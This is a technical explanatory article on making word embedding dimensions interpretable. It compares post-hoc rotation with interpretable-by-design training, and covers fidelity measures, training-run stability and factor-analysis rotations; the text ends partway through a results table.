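# Interpretable word embeddings: transforming an existing space versus training a new one, and what each loses of the original

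## Why are the dimensions of a word embedding hard to read, and what are the two ways to fix it?

A word embedding assigns every word in a vocabulary a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, often 300 of them. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a program can treat *lawyer* and *attorney* as near-equivalents instead of two unrelated symbols. But a single number in the list, such as the 57th coordinate of *lawyer*, usually means nothing to a person. Work on interpretable word embeddings aims for vectors whose individual coordinates, or dimensions, people can read. A high value in one dimension might mean that the word has to do with food, and a high value in another that it has to do with warfare. Some methods transform an existing embedding, and others train a new one. With either approach, the result may differ from the ordinary dense embedding, here called the original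 space, in more than readability.

### How words become vectors

The usual algorithms learn from raw text, without a dictionary or labels. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words that appear around it.

Skip-gram, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes and extends, turns this idea into a prediction task. The algorithm moves through a corpus word by word and adjusts the vectors so that the current word's vector predicts the words a few places to its left and right. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the current word and one for when it is a neighbour. The predicted probability of a neighbour rises with the dot product of the current word's vector and the neighbour's vector (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products).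 Computing the exact probability would require summing at every step over the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Mikolov and colleagues therefore propose negative sampling, in which the model learns to distinguish a true neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random (two to five are enough on a large corpus). This raises the dot product for the true neighbour and lowers it for the random words.

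GloVe, the other standard algorithm, starts from counts. It first tallies how often each pair of words occurs close together and then looks for vectors that reproduce the tallies. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

$$J = \sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{T}\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

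$V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$. The vectors $w_i$ and $\tilde{w}_j$ represent word $i$ as the current word and word $j$ as its context, $w_i^{T}\tilde{w}_j$ is their dot product, and $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$ are one adjustable number per word. The weight $f$ keeps rare co-occurrences from having too much influence. If two words often occur near each other, $\log X_{ij}$ is large, and the dot product has to be large to match it. After training, GloVe averages the two vectors of each word into one.

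To compare two finished vectors, people mostly use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A word's nearest neighbour is the other word with the highest cosine similarity to it.

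### What an unreadable dimension looks like

In both algorithms, the objective depends on the word vectors only through dot products. Training doesn't tie individual coordinates to specific concepts, so the resulting coordinates are largely arbitrary.

The usual way to read a dimension is to sort the vocabulary by its value on that coordinate alone and look at the top words. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, did this for skip-gram vectors trained on English Wikipedia, before and after they rotated the axes to make them easier to read. They picked five dimensions at random from each version, so the rows below do not correspond to one another.

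| Original skip-gram dimensions | Dimensions after rotation |
|---|---|
| householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic | twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet |
| score, two, best, three, four | receptors, receptor, neurons, apoptosis, neuronal |
| mining, footballer, population, laps, settled | pennsylvania, ohio, maryland, philadelphia, illinois |
| density, census, fourier, editor, photos | paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter |
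| money, toured, season, announced, banned | that, which, when, where, but |

On the left, only the second row suggests a theme, numbers, and *best* and *score* fit it loosely. On the right, most readers could immediately say what the words in each row have in common. The last row on the right groups words by grammar, so a readable dimension need not be a topic.

The original space contains the concepts, but they are spread across its dimensions. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and measured how strongly each dimension separates the words of a human-made category from the rest of the vocabulary. One dimension responded mainly to the sciences, another to a mix of housing, rooms and sciences, and a third weakly to many categories. A few dimensions held most of the information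 about mathematics, while information about animals and tools was spread over many. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results, with the dimensions in a different order.

A raw coordinate can also mislead because dimensions have different averages. In the same GloVe space, words for jobs average 0.38 on dimension 221 and 0.44 on dimension 57, while the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 and −0.05, respectively. Of the two, only dimension 57 separates job words from the rest of the vocabulary. In a dense dimension, a concept can also appear among the most negative values as well as the most positive.

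### Transforming a finished space, or training a new one

A post-hoc transformation changes word vectors after they have been trained, without using the training corpus again. The simplest example is rotation. Park and colleagues took a table of 306,491 words by 300 dimensions and multiplied it by a 300-by-300 matrix. They chose the matrix so that each word and each dimension would have a few large values and many small ones. The same procedure works on any published embedding.

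Interpretable-by-design training learns the vectors from a corpus under an objective or constraint meant to make single dimensions readable. In their 2018 paper, Şenel and colleagues drew up 300 concepts from *Roget's Thesaurus*, such as *government* and *food*, each with a list of words, and assigned each concept to one of 300 dimensions. They then added a term to the GloVe objective that penalises a listed word for having a low value on its concept's dimension. Because this kind of training doesn't start from an existing space, it is harder to say what it has changed. The usual comparison is with vectors trained by the same algorithm on the same corpus without the extra term.

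The choice between transforming an existing embedding and training a new one follows a wider division in research on explaining language models. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey, separates post-hoc methods, which people apply after training, from intrinsic methods, which depend on a model that is interpretable by design. It lists the rotation of embeddings as post-hoc. A transformed embedding replaces the original, so it can perform better or worse. The survey's statement that post-hoc methods are guaranteed not to affect performance therefore holds for explanations that leave the model unchanged, but not for transformed embeddings. The survey also cautions that interpretability by design remains a claim until someone has checked it, which applies to newly trained embeddings too.

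Sparse recoding is a borderline case. It rewrites each finished dense vector as a longer vector with few non-zero entries. The sparse vectors that Park and colleagues used for comparison had 3,000 dimensions, while the originals had 300. Because it uses finished vectors and doesn't return to the corpus, it is post-hoc by the definition above, and Şenel and colleagues (2018) count it as post-processing. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, instead group it with algorithms that learn new embeddings, which they contrast with their own aim of making existing dense vectors readable. Both classifications are reasonable, because the method starts from a finished space but produces new coordinates that need not preserve the old distances.

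### How to tell whether a dimension is readable

The standard test of interpretability is word intrusion, which *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. A person sees the five most probable words of one topic mixed in random order with a sixth word, the intruder, and has to find the intruder. Most people pick out *apple* from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. When the five topic words have no clear connection, people guess, and a guess is right one time in six. The intruder must be improbable in the topic being tested, so that it does not fit by accident, and probable in some other topic, so that it does not stand out merely for being rare. Eight paid online workers answered each question, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder.

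For embeddings, dimensions replace topics. Park and colleagues describe the usual method, which combines the five highest-ranking words on a dimension with an intruder, a word from the lower half of that dimension that ranks in the top tenth of another. In 2018, Şenel and colleagues used four top words and one intruder, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in six to one in five, so raw percentages from different papers are not directly comparable. Results also depend on what readers know. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge, and the dimension with *apoptosis* in the table above is readable mainly to people who know the word.

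Testing with people is slow and expensive when each method produces hundreds of dimensions. Şenel and colleagues objected in 2017 that it gives only a yes or no for each dimension. That is true of one person's answer, but when several people take the test, the share who find the intruder is a graded score.

Park and colleagues replaced the human judge with a distance ratio, adapted from earlier work. Take the top $k = 5$ words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ of dimension $a$ and an intruder, and let the distance between two words be their cosine distance, usually 1 minus the cosine similarity. Then

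$$D_a^{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\text{dist}(w_i,w_j), \qquad D_a^{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(w_i,w_{\text{intruder}})$$

and the dimension's score is $D_a^{\text{inter}} / D_a^{\text{intra}}$. If the top words lie 0.4 apart on average and the intruder lies 0.8 from them, the ratio is 2. A ratio near 1 means that the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from each other. Park and colleagues repeated the calculation three times per dimension and averaged over all dimensions.

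The ratio is calculated from the embedding's own distances, without human judgment, so it need not reflect what people would see, as Şenel and colleagues pointed out in 2017. An embedding that wrongly places unrelated words close together can still score high. The ratio is also hard to compare between spaces. If a method changes the distances, the ratio changes both because different words reach the top of each dimension and because the distances used to score them are different. We can attribute a higher ratio entirely to better-matched top words only if the method leaves all distances unchanged.

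Şenel and colleagues proposed a different automatic score in the same 2017 paper, with human judgement built in beforehand. They took word lists made for schoolchildren and other learners, filtered them, and obtained SEMCAT, a set of 110 categories covering 6,559 words, with about 91 words in an average category. The score measures how much of a category turns up at one end of a dimension. For dimension $i$ and category $j$, with $S_j$ the category's words and $n_j$ their number,

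$$IS^{+}_{i,j} = \frac{|S_j \cap V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j} \times 100$$

where $V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)$ is the set of the $\lambda n_j$ highest words on the dimension. Suppose a category has 40 words and $\lambda$ is 5, the value Şenel and colleagues recommend. The score then looks at the top 200 words, and if 30 of the 40 are among them it is 75. The same calculation at the bottom of the dimension gives $IS^{-}_{i,j}$. A dimension's score is its best result over both ends and all categories, and the embedding's score is the average over dimensions.

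Their 2018 paper loosened the formula so that a dimension could also get credit for capturing a coherent part of a category. For every group size $n$ from a chosen minimum up to $n_j$, the new formula counts the category's words among the dimension's top $\lambda n$ words and divides by $n$. The score is the highest result. A smaller minimum can raise the score but never lower it, so SEMCAT figures mean little unless the formula version and settings are reported with them.

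SEMCAT can only be used to identify concepts covered by its word lists. Şenel and colleagues removed words that shared only a part of speech, so a grammatical dimension such as *that, which, when, where, but* matches little in SEMCAT, even if a person could easily label it. The score also favours methods that build their dimensions from word lists. Şenel and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 for concepts that appear in both their thesaurus groups and SEMCAT, but noted that the two resources were created independently.

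### Similarity and analogy benchmarks

The comparison covers readability and how much of the original space survives. Most papers measure the second with standard tests of embedding quality.

Word similarity benchmarks are lists of word pairs that people have rated. WordSim-353 and RG-65 contain 353 and 65 pairs of fairly common English words, such as *computer* and *internet*, according to *The Sum of Its Parts* (2015), a paper on learning word and phrase vectors. SimLex-999 measures similarity rather than relatedness, so *doctor* and *hospital*, which are related but different kinds of thing, should get a low rating. To score an embedding, researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair and report the Spearman correlation between the pairs' order by cosine and their order by human rating, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Papers often average the scores over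 many lists. The 2018 average by Şenel and colleagues covers 13 lists and gives one with 30 pairs the same weight as one with 3,500.

The standard analogy test comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). Each question has the form "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?". The program computes the vector for *Berlin* minus *Germany* plus *France* and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three words in the question. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym of the right answer is marked wrong. The test has 8,869 semantic questions, on capitals, currencies, American cities and family relations, and 10,675 syntactic ones, on features such as plurals, past tenses and comparatives. The questions are somewhat less varied than these totals suggest, because Mikolov and colleagues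 made them by combining short lists of word pairs. About 2,500 of them come from a list of 68 American cities and their states.

Both kinds of benchmark use whole vectors and their cosines, never a single coordinate, so an embedding can score very well on them and still look like the left-hand column of the table. The scores are also only indirect evidence that a space has kept its geometry, because an embedding's correlation with human ratings can hold steady or improve while many words' nearest neighbours change.

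Some papers also test embeddings on a practical task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. They average the vectors of the words in each review and train a classifier on the averages. Because they train a new classifier for each embedding, it can partly adapt to a method's changes to the coordinates. Steady accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the distances between words have been preserved than a steady similarity score is.

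## What counts as staying faithful to the original space?

People say an embedding "preserves" the original space when it keeps every distance between words, but also when it only reaches a similar score on a similarity test. A claim of fidelity is therefore hard to assess until we know which sense is meant. We can distinguish four senses, from strict to loose.

### Four grades of fidelity

The strictest standard is to keep the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of word vectors. Dot products determine lengths, distances and angles. For example, the squared distance between $u$ and $v$ is $u \cdot u + v \cdot v - 2\,u \cdot v$. Two embeddings with the same Gram matrix therefore have the same geometry, and only their coordinates can differ.

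A weaker requirement is that each word keeps the same nearest neighbours, for instance the closest ten, even if the cosine similarities change. This is enough for looking up related words, but not for a program that acts when a similarity passes a fixed threshold.

Recoverability is a different standard that requires an inverse map from the new vectors back to the old ones. The new vectors then hold all the information in the old ones, even if the distances between them are quite different. If an invertible matrix $C$ has turned each vector $x$ into $Cx$, a linear classifier can make the same decisions from either version. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so replacing the weights $w$ with $C^{-T}w$ gives the same total as before. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so it can change.

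The loosest grade is a similar score on benchmarks.

A transformation that leaves the Gram matrix unchanged can be inverted, and it preserves each word's neighbours and the embeddings' benchmark scores, at least on benchmarks that use cosines or distances. An invertible map can still change a word's neighbours, and a map can preserve neighbours without being invertible.

### A three-word example

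In a hypothetical example, three words have the two-dimensional vectors $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, and people rate $a$ and $b$ as the most similar pair, then $b$ and $c$, then $a$ and $c$. All three vectors have length 1, so their cosines equal their dot products. The vector $b$ lies between the other two, somewhat closer to $a$. The last column gives the Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

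| Version | cos *ab* | cos *bc* | cos *ac* | Nearest to *b* | Reversible? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | *a* | – | 1 |
| Rotated 45° anticlockwise | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | *a* | yes | 1 |
| Second axis stretched by 20% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 | *a* | yes | 1 |
| Second axis doubled | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0 | *c* | yes | 0.5 |
| Rotated 45°, negatives set to zero | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.71 | *c* | no | 0.5 |

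The rotation changes every coordinate. The vectors become roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(0.14, 0.99)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, yet all the cosines stay the same.

Stretching the second axis pulls $b$ towards $c$. A 20% stretch changes the cosines but not the neighbours. Once the stretch exceeds one third, $c$ replaces $a$ as the nearest neighbour of $b$, and doubling the axis is well past that point. Halving the doubled axis would restore the original space exactly.

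The last version starts from the rotated vectors and replaces the one negative entry with zero, which moves $c$ from $(-0.71, 0.71)$ to $(0, 0.71)$. The words $a$ and $c$ were perpendicular and now have a cosine of 0.71. The original $c$ can't be recovered from the result, because any vector with a negative first coordinate and a second coordinate of 0.71 would also become $(0, 0.71)$. Clipping is the crudest way to obtain non-negative coordinates, and vectors with such coordinates can never have a negative cosine.

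Two spaces can have the same score and still differ. Three versions have a perfect score, although the cosines in one of them have changed. The two versions that score 0.5 differ completely on $a$ and $c$. The score changes only when the order of the listed pairs changes. WordSim-353 covers 353 pairs, while the vocabulary that Park and colleagues rotated contains about 47 billion.

### Measuring the distance between two spaces

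Subtracting one table of coordinates from another doesn't work as a measure of fidelity, since a harmless rotation would produce a large difference. Yin (2018), in *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings*, proposes comparing the Gram matrices instead. Let $E$ and $\hat{E}$ be two embeddings of the same vocabulary, with one word per row and with $v_i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ as the two vectors of word $i$. The pairwise inner product loss, or PIP loss, is

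$$\lVert EE^{T} - \hat{E}\hat{E}^{T} \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left( v_i \cdot v_j - \hat{v}_i \cdot \hat{v}_j \right)^2}$$

People usually credit the measure to a conference paper that Yin and Yuanyuan Shen published the same year. In the three-word example, after scaling all vectors to length 1, the loss is 0 for the rotation, 0.13 for the 20% stretch, 0.48 for the doubled axis and 1.14 for the clipped version. The loss therefore distinguishes the two versions that had the same score. It also works when the embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, as in a sparse recoding of 300 dimensions into 3,000, because a Gram matrix always has one row and one column per word.

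Yin outlines a proof that the loss is small exactly when two embeddings agree on similarities and on the vector differences behind analogies. The outline assumes that the vectors of both embeddings have the same average squared length.

The sum takes a lot of computation for a large vocabulary, and its size depends on how many words it covers. Rettenmeier (2020) addresses both problems in *Word Embeddings*, a master's thesis on how much embeddings vary between training runs. Rettenmeier scales every vector to length 1 and divides the loss by twice the number of words, which gives half the root-mean-square change in cosine over all pairs of words. When words are ranked by how much they have changed, a random sample of 10,000 comparison words gives almost exactly the same order as the full vocabulary.

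However, the loss barely changes if a method alters only the similarities between close neighbours, because it averages over all pairs of words in the vocabulary, and nearly all of those pairs are unrelated.

Procrustes alignment takes another route. It turns one embedding to fit the other as closely as possible and then compares the coordinates directly. (The name comes from the host in Greek myth who made every guest fit his bed.) With $A$ and $B$ as the two tables of vectors, it looks for the orthogonal matrix $Q$, a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, that minimises the remaining difference:

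$$\min_{Q^{T}Q = I} \lVert AQ - B \rVert_F, \qquad Q = UV^{T} \ \text{ where } \ A^{T}B = U\Sigma V^{T}$$

The formula on the right uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into an orthogonal part, a set of non-negative scale factors (the singular values) and another orthogonal part. If $B$ is only a rotated copy of $A$, alignment makes the two match exactly. Otherwise, the distance between a word's two aligned vectors shows how far that word has moved. If one embedding has fewer dimensions, columns of zeros can be added to make the dimensions equal.

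The two measures agree on what counts as identical. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, explains why, for two trainings of the same model that give nearly the same cosines. Call the tables of vectors $M_1$ and $M_2$, and suppose $M_1M_1^{T} \approx M_2M_2^{T}$. Decompose each as $M_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^{T}$. The Gram matrix alone determines $U_i$ and $\Sigma_i$, because the columns of $U_i$ are its eigenvectors and the squares of the singular values are its eigenvalues. The two trainings can therefore share one $U$ and one $\Sigma$, and only $V_1$ and $V_2$ differ. It follows that $M_1V_1 \approx U\Sigma \approx M_2V_2$, so

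$$M_2 \approx M_1Q, \qquad Q = V_1V_2^{T}$$

$Q$ is orthogonal, so the embeddings from the second training are roughly a rotated copy of those from the first. Zobnin assumes that the singular values are all different and none is zero. When some are nearly equal, the corresponding columns of $U$ are poorly determined, and this way of finding $Q$ becomes unreliable. Identical Gram matrices still always imply a rotation.

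Zobnin's experiment fits the argument. Zobnin trained two 100-dimensional models on Russian Wikipedia, rotated each by its own $V$, and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each dimension. The leading dimensions of the rotated models shared many of these words, far more than the unrotated dimensions did. The later dimensions, whose singular values were very close together, did not match reliably.

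Yin offers as evidence two plots of character vectors from separate runs of word2vec, the software that includes skip-gram. One plot looks like a rotated copy of the other. This is weaker support, because the plotting method, t-SNE, has no fixed orientation.

### The original space is one of many equally good solutions

So far the original space has served as a fixed reference. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that it is less fixed than it looks. Multiply every word vector $w$ by an invertible matrix $C$, and every context vector $\tilde{w}$ by the transposed inverse of $C$, and the dot products on which the skip-gram and GloVe objectives depend stay the same:

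$$(Cw)^{T}(C^{-T}\tilde{w}) = w^{T}\tilde{w}$$

The doubled axis in the three-word example is a case of this. A context vector $(0.5, 1)$ has a dot product of $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$ with $b = (0.8, 0.6)$. Doubling the second coordinate of $b$ and halving that of the context vector leaves the product at $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$. The training objective has the same value for the original and doubled versions, but $b$'s nearest neighbour changes.

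Statisticians call a solution non-identifiable when other solutions satisfy its objective equally well. Many changes to an embedding leave the objective unchanged, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling also leave the results of cosine-based tests unchanged. For an embedding with $d$ dimensions, Carrington and colleagues calculate that there are $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ independent ways to change the cosines without changing the objective. For 300 dimensions, there are 45,149.

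To see how much this matters, they compared the Spearman correlations of published 300-dimensional vectors with those of two alternatives. For the first, they made the dimensions perpendicular and equal in size across the vocabulary, a constraint closely related to whitening that removes all the ambiguity except rotation. For the second, they searched for the 300 scale factors, one per dimension, that gave the best test score.

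| Test | Vectors | As published | Constrained | Best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | GloVe | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| WordSim-353 | word2vec | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| SimLex-999 | GloVe | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| SimLex-999 | word2vec | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The last column shows how far scores can move, but not how much they would improve on new words. Carrington and colleagues tuned 300 numbers on the same few hundred pairs they used for scoring, and they say that real use would need separate test data. The constrained vectors involve no such tuning, yet their scores still differ from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.055, with three higher and one lower. Score differences of that size between two embeddings can therefore come from the choice among equivalent solutions.

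Carrington and colleagues point out that GloVe's combination of each word's two vectors is generally not itself an optimal solution. The word2vec rows are a cleaner demonstration than the GloVe rows because word2vec keeps only the word vectors.

The original space does not seem to be a random draw from the solution set. When Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random maps to the GloVe vectors, the original scored towards the top of the range, though some of the altered versions beat it. Training is also much more repeatable than the theory requires. Rettenmeier trained word2vec 128 times on shuffled copies of English Wikipedia, and in the four runs listed individually the cosine between *cat* and *dog* was always between 0.678 and 0.684. If each run landed on an arbitrary member of the solution set, that cosine could be almost anything. The objective does not favour the original space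 over the rest of the set, so something else, such as the starting values or the way training updates the vectors, must lead the usual software to nearly the same space each time, up to rotation.

An oblique rotation or any other invertible linear map can lower the scores without losing anything the algorithm learned from the corpus. The lower scores still matter to anyone who has built a search tool on the original cosines. A higher score after such a map does not show fidelity, because an orthogonal rotation would have left the score unchanged.

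### How much do two copies of the same embedding differ?

Two training runs with the same algorithm, settings and corpus give slightly different cosines between word vectors, because training starts from random values and makes random choices along the way. This variation is the noise level for any comparison. If a readable embedding differs from the original by no more than two ordinary training runs differ from each other, there is little reason to call the difference a loss.

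Most studies measure faithfulness to the original space by neighbour overlap. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) take a word's ten nearest neighbours in each of two embeddings and count the share that appears in both. For three word2vec models trained on arts articles from *The New York Times*, the lists for *international* shared an average of four words out of ten. All three contained *metropolitan* and *national*, while *ballet* was near the top of two lists and missing from the third. The corpus was tiny by the field's standards, at about 28,000 sentences. Wendlandt and colleagues also report average overlaps of 22% to 47% for different parts of speech, but those averages include comparisons between different corpora and algorithms, so they overstate the variation caused by retraining alone.

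Overlap is higher with larger corpora. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, used four corpora of 41 to 49 million words and changed only the random seed. After 30 passes through the text, overlap was still below 60% for GloVe and for the word2vec variant that predicts a word from its neighbours. It was around 90% for fastText, which builds word vectors from the vectors of letter sequences. GloVe's overlap rose during the first five passes and then fell. All three algorithms became more stable as the number of dimensions grew, up to about 300. Overlap dropped when the two embeddings had different numbers of dimensions, which complicates the comparison for any readable embedding that changes that number.

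The choice of texts in the corpus can change an embedding more than the random seed does. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) trained 50 models in each of three conditions: the same documents in the same order, the same documents shuffled, and a bootstrap sample, which draws documents at random with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. Resampling increased the variation for all four algorithms they tested. In seven skip-gram models of opinions from a US appeals court, no word appeared in all seven lists of the ten words closest to *pregnancy*. One list began with *viability*, *pregnancies* and *abortion*, while another included *incarceration* and *visit*. For some words, two lists had nothing in common. These results set an upper range for small collections, but they are the wrong baseline for comparing two embeddings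 trained on identical text.

Neighbour lists can change this much while the cosines barely change, because many neighbours are almost tied. In one of Rettenmeier's runs on English Wikipedia, the tenth neighbour of *momentum* was *relativistic*, with a cosine of 0.572, and the fifteenth was *velocity*, with 0.564. In the next run, *velocity* rose to eighth place with 0.582 and *relativistic* fell to sixteenth with 0.564. Eight of the ten neighbours stayed on the list, and none of the listed cosines changed by more than about 0.025.

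Rettenmeier tested this explanation by predicting each word's overlap as if all cosines varied by the same amount and words differed only in how crowded their neighbourhoods were. For the single nearest neighbour, the predictions correlated with the measured overlap at 0.968 or higher for three algorithms in seven languages. Rettenmeier concludes that overlap is practically independent of how far a word's vector has moved. That seems right for comparing one word with another, but it is too strong for comparing whole embeddings, because the prediction also depends on the overall amount of variation, and more variation reorders more neighbours. Low overlap for one word may only mean that it has many near-ties, whereas a drop in average overlap for the same words and algorithm indicates a broader change in the embedding.

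The PIP loss gives a noise level without this complication. Doubling Rettenmeier's figures for English Wikipedia gives the typical change in a cosine between two runs:

| Algorithm | Same documents, same order | Shuffled documents | Resampled documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| GloVe | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.093 |
| fastText | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.048 |

Rettenmeier had to cut GloVe's training short on the English corpus, so that row is less certain. On the same or shuffled documents, fastText has the largest changes here, although Borah and colleagues found it the most stable by neighbour overlap. The corpora, settings and measures all differ. Borah and colleagues compared only each word's nearest neighbours, where fastText may well rank words with similar spelling far ahead of the rest, while the PIP loss covers all pairs of words. A method can look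 faithful by one measure but not the other, so it is safest to report both.

Benchmark scores vary between training runs. Across 128 fastText runs, accuracy on English analogies ranged from 73.7% to 74.8%. In Finnish, where the test has only about 1,000 questions, it ranged from 38.6% to 47.4%. A one-point gain or loss between two runs on the English test is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Rettenmeier recommends reporting the mean and variance over at least five runs.

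A post-hoc transformation starts from one fixed set of vectors, so every difference between before and after comes from the transformation, and the variation between training runs only helps to judge whether the difference is large. With interpretable-by-design training, the readable embedding and its unconstrained counterpart usually come from separate runs, so some of the difference between them may come from that variation. Suppose they share 50% of their neighbours. If two unconstrained copies share 55%, the interpretability constraint explains very little of the disagreement, but if the copies share 90%, the constraint explains most of it.

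As a control, *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces* (2023) compares embeddings of European English with each other as well as with North American ones. Overlap is higher within the dialect than between dialects, which is some reason to attribute the extra disagreement to dialect. The equivalent control for an interpretable embedding is to train at least two unconstrained copies and measure their overlap before comparing either with the interpretable version.

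## Can a rotation make dimensions readable at no cost?

An orthogonal rotation preserves the Gram matrix, and therefore every distance, angle and neighbour. Choosing a set of perpendicular axes in 300 dimensions means setting 44,850 independent numbers, and all choices preserve these properties. A method only needs a rule for finding axes that people can read. Some methods choose axes on which few words have large values, whatever those words are. Others start from a list of labelled words and turn one axis towards the concept behind the labels.

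### Simple structure

Psychologists met the problem long before word embeddings existed. Factor analysis summarises the answers to a questionnaire with a few underlying factors and gives each question a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly the two are connected. The factors that come out of the calculation are as arbitrary as the dimensions of an embedding, so analysts rotate them. Park and colleagues, who brought the technique to word vectors, illustrate it with a questionnaire for engineering students. Four of its six items are enough to show the effect:

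| Item | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared to define the problem | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Prepared to think up solutions | 0.78 | −0.39 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Finds engineering topics interesting | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Engineering fascinates me | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Before the rotation, every item loads heavily on factor 1. Afterwards, factor 1 is about solving problems and factor 2 is about interest in the subject. The psychologist Louis Thurstone called this pattern, in which each item has large loadings on few factors and small ones on the rest, simple structure. The same procedure applies to an embedding, with words as the items and dimensions as the factors.

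In 1970, Charles Crawford and George Ferguson published a formula for how far a table is from simple structure. Let $\Lambda$ be the rotated table, with $p$ words as rows, $m$ dimensions as columns and entries $\lambda_{ij}$. Then

$$f(\Lambda) = (1-\kappa)\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

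The first part is large when a word has sizeable values on several dimensions, and the second is large when a dimension has sizeable values for many words. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The method searches for the rotation that minimizes $f$.

We can see what this search does by squaring the sum of one word's squared coordinates:

$$\Big(\sum_{j}\lambda_{ij}^2\Big)^2 = \sum_{j}\lambda_{ij}^4 + \sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2$$

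The left side is the fourth power of the word vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change. The two sums on the right therefore have a fixed total, so reducing the cross-products means raising the fourth powers. For a given length, the fourth powers add up to more when a few coordinates are large than when many are middling. For a vector of length 1 at $(0.71, 0.71)$, the fourth powers and the cross-products each add up to 0.5. At $(0.8, 0.6)$ the figures are 0.54 and 0.46, and at $(1, 0)$ they are 1 and 0.

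The same identity works down the columns. If $c_j$ is the sum of the squared values on dimension $j$, the whole criterion becomes

$$f(\Lambda) = \text{constant} - \sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}^4 + \kappa\sum_{j}c_j^2$$

The total of the $c_j$ is fixed, so the last term is smallest when all dimensions have equal shares. It acts as a penalty on rotations that load too much onto a few dimensions. The named versions of the method differ only in the size of this penalty:

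- Quartimax sets $\kappa = 0$ and simply maximises the fourth powers. With no penalty, it can leave one general dimension on which most words have large values.
- Varimax sets $\kappa = 1/p$. The quantity it maximises is then proportional to the variance of the squared values within each dimension, added up over dimensions, which explains the name.
- Parsimax sets $\kappa = (m-1)/(p+m-2)$. For the table that Park and colleagues rotated, this comes to about 0.001, although their paper prints 0.0001. The varimax value is about 0.000003.
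- Factor parsimony sets $\kappa = 1$. For a large vocabulary the penalty then dwarfs the fourth powers, because it grows with the square of the number of words. The rotation does little except even out the dimensions.

No formula gives the best rotation, so Park and colleagues use an algorithm that improves the rotation matrix in small steps while keeping it orthogonal. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) points out that the varimax criterion is not convex, and that even if its solution is unique, the order and signs of the axes are arbitrary. The algorithm can also stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

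### Better top words, identical distances

Park and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe on English Wikipedia (5.3 million articles, 1.68 billion words), leaving out words that occurred fewer than 50 times. They then applied all four versions of the criterion to the 300-dimensional vectors and calculated the distance ratio, their automatic stand-in for the word intrusion test.

| Axes | Skip-gram | GloVe |
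|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
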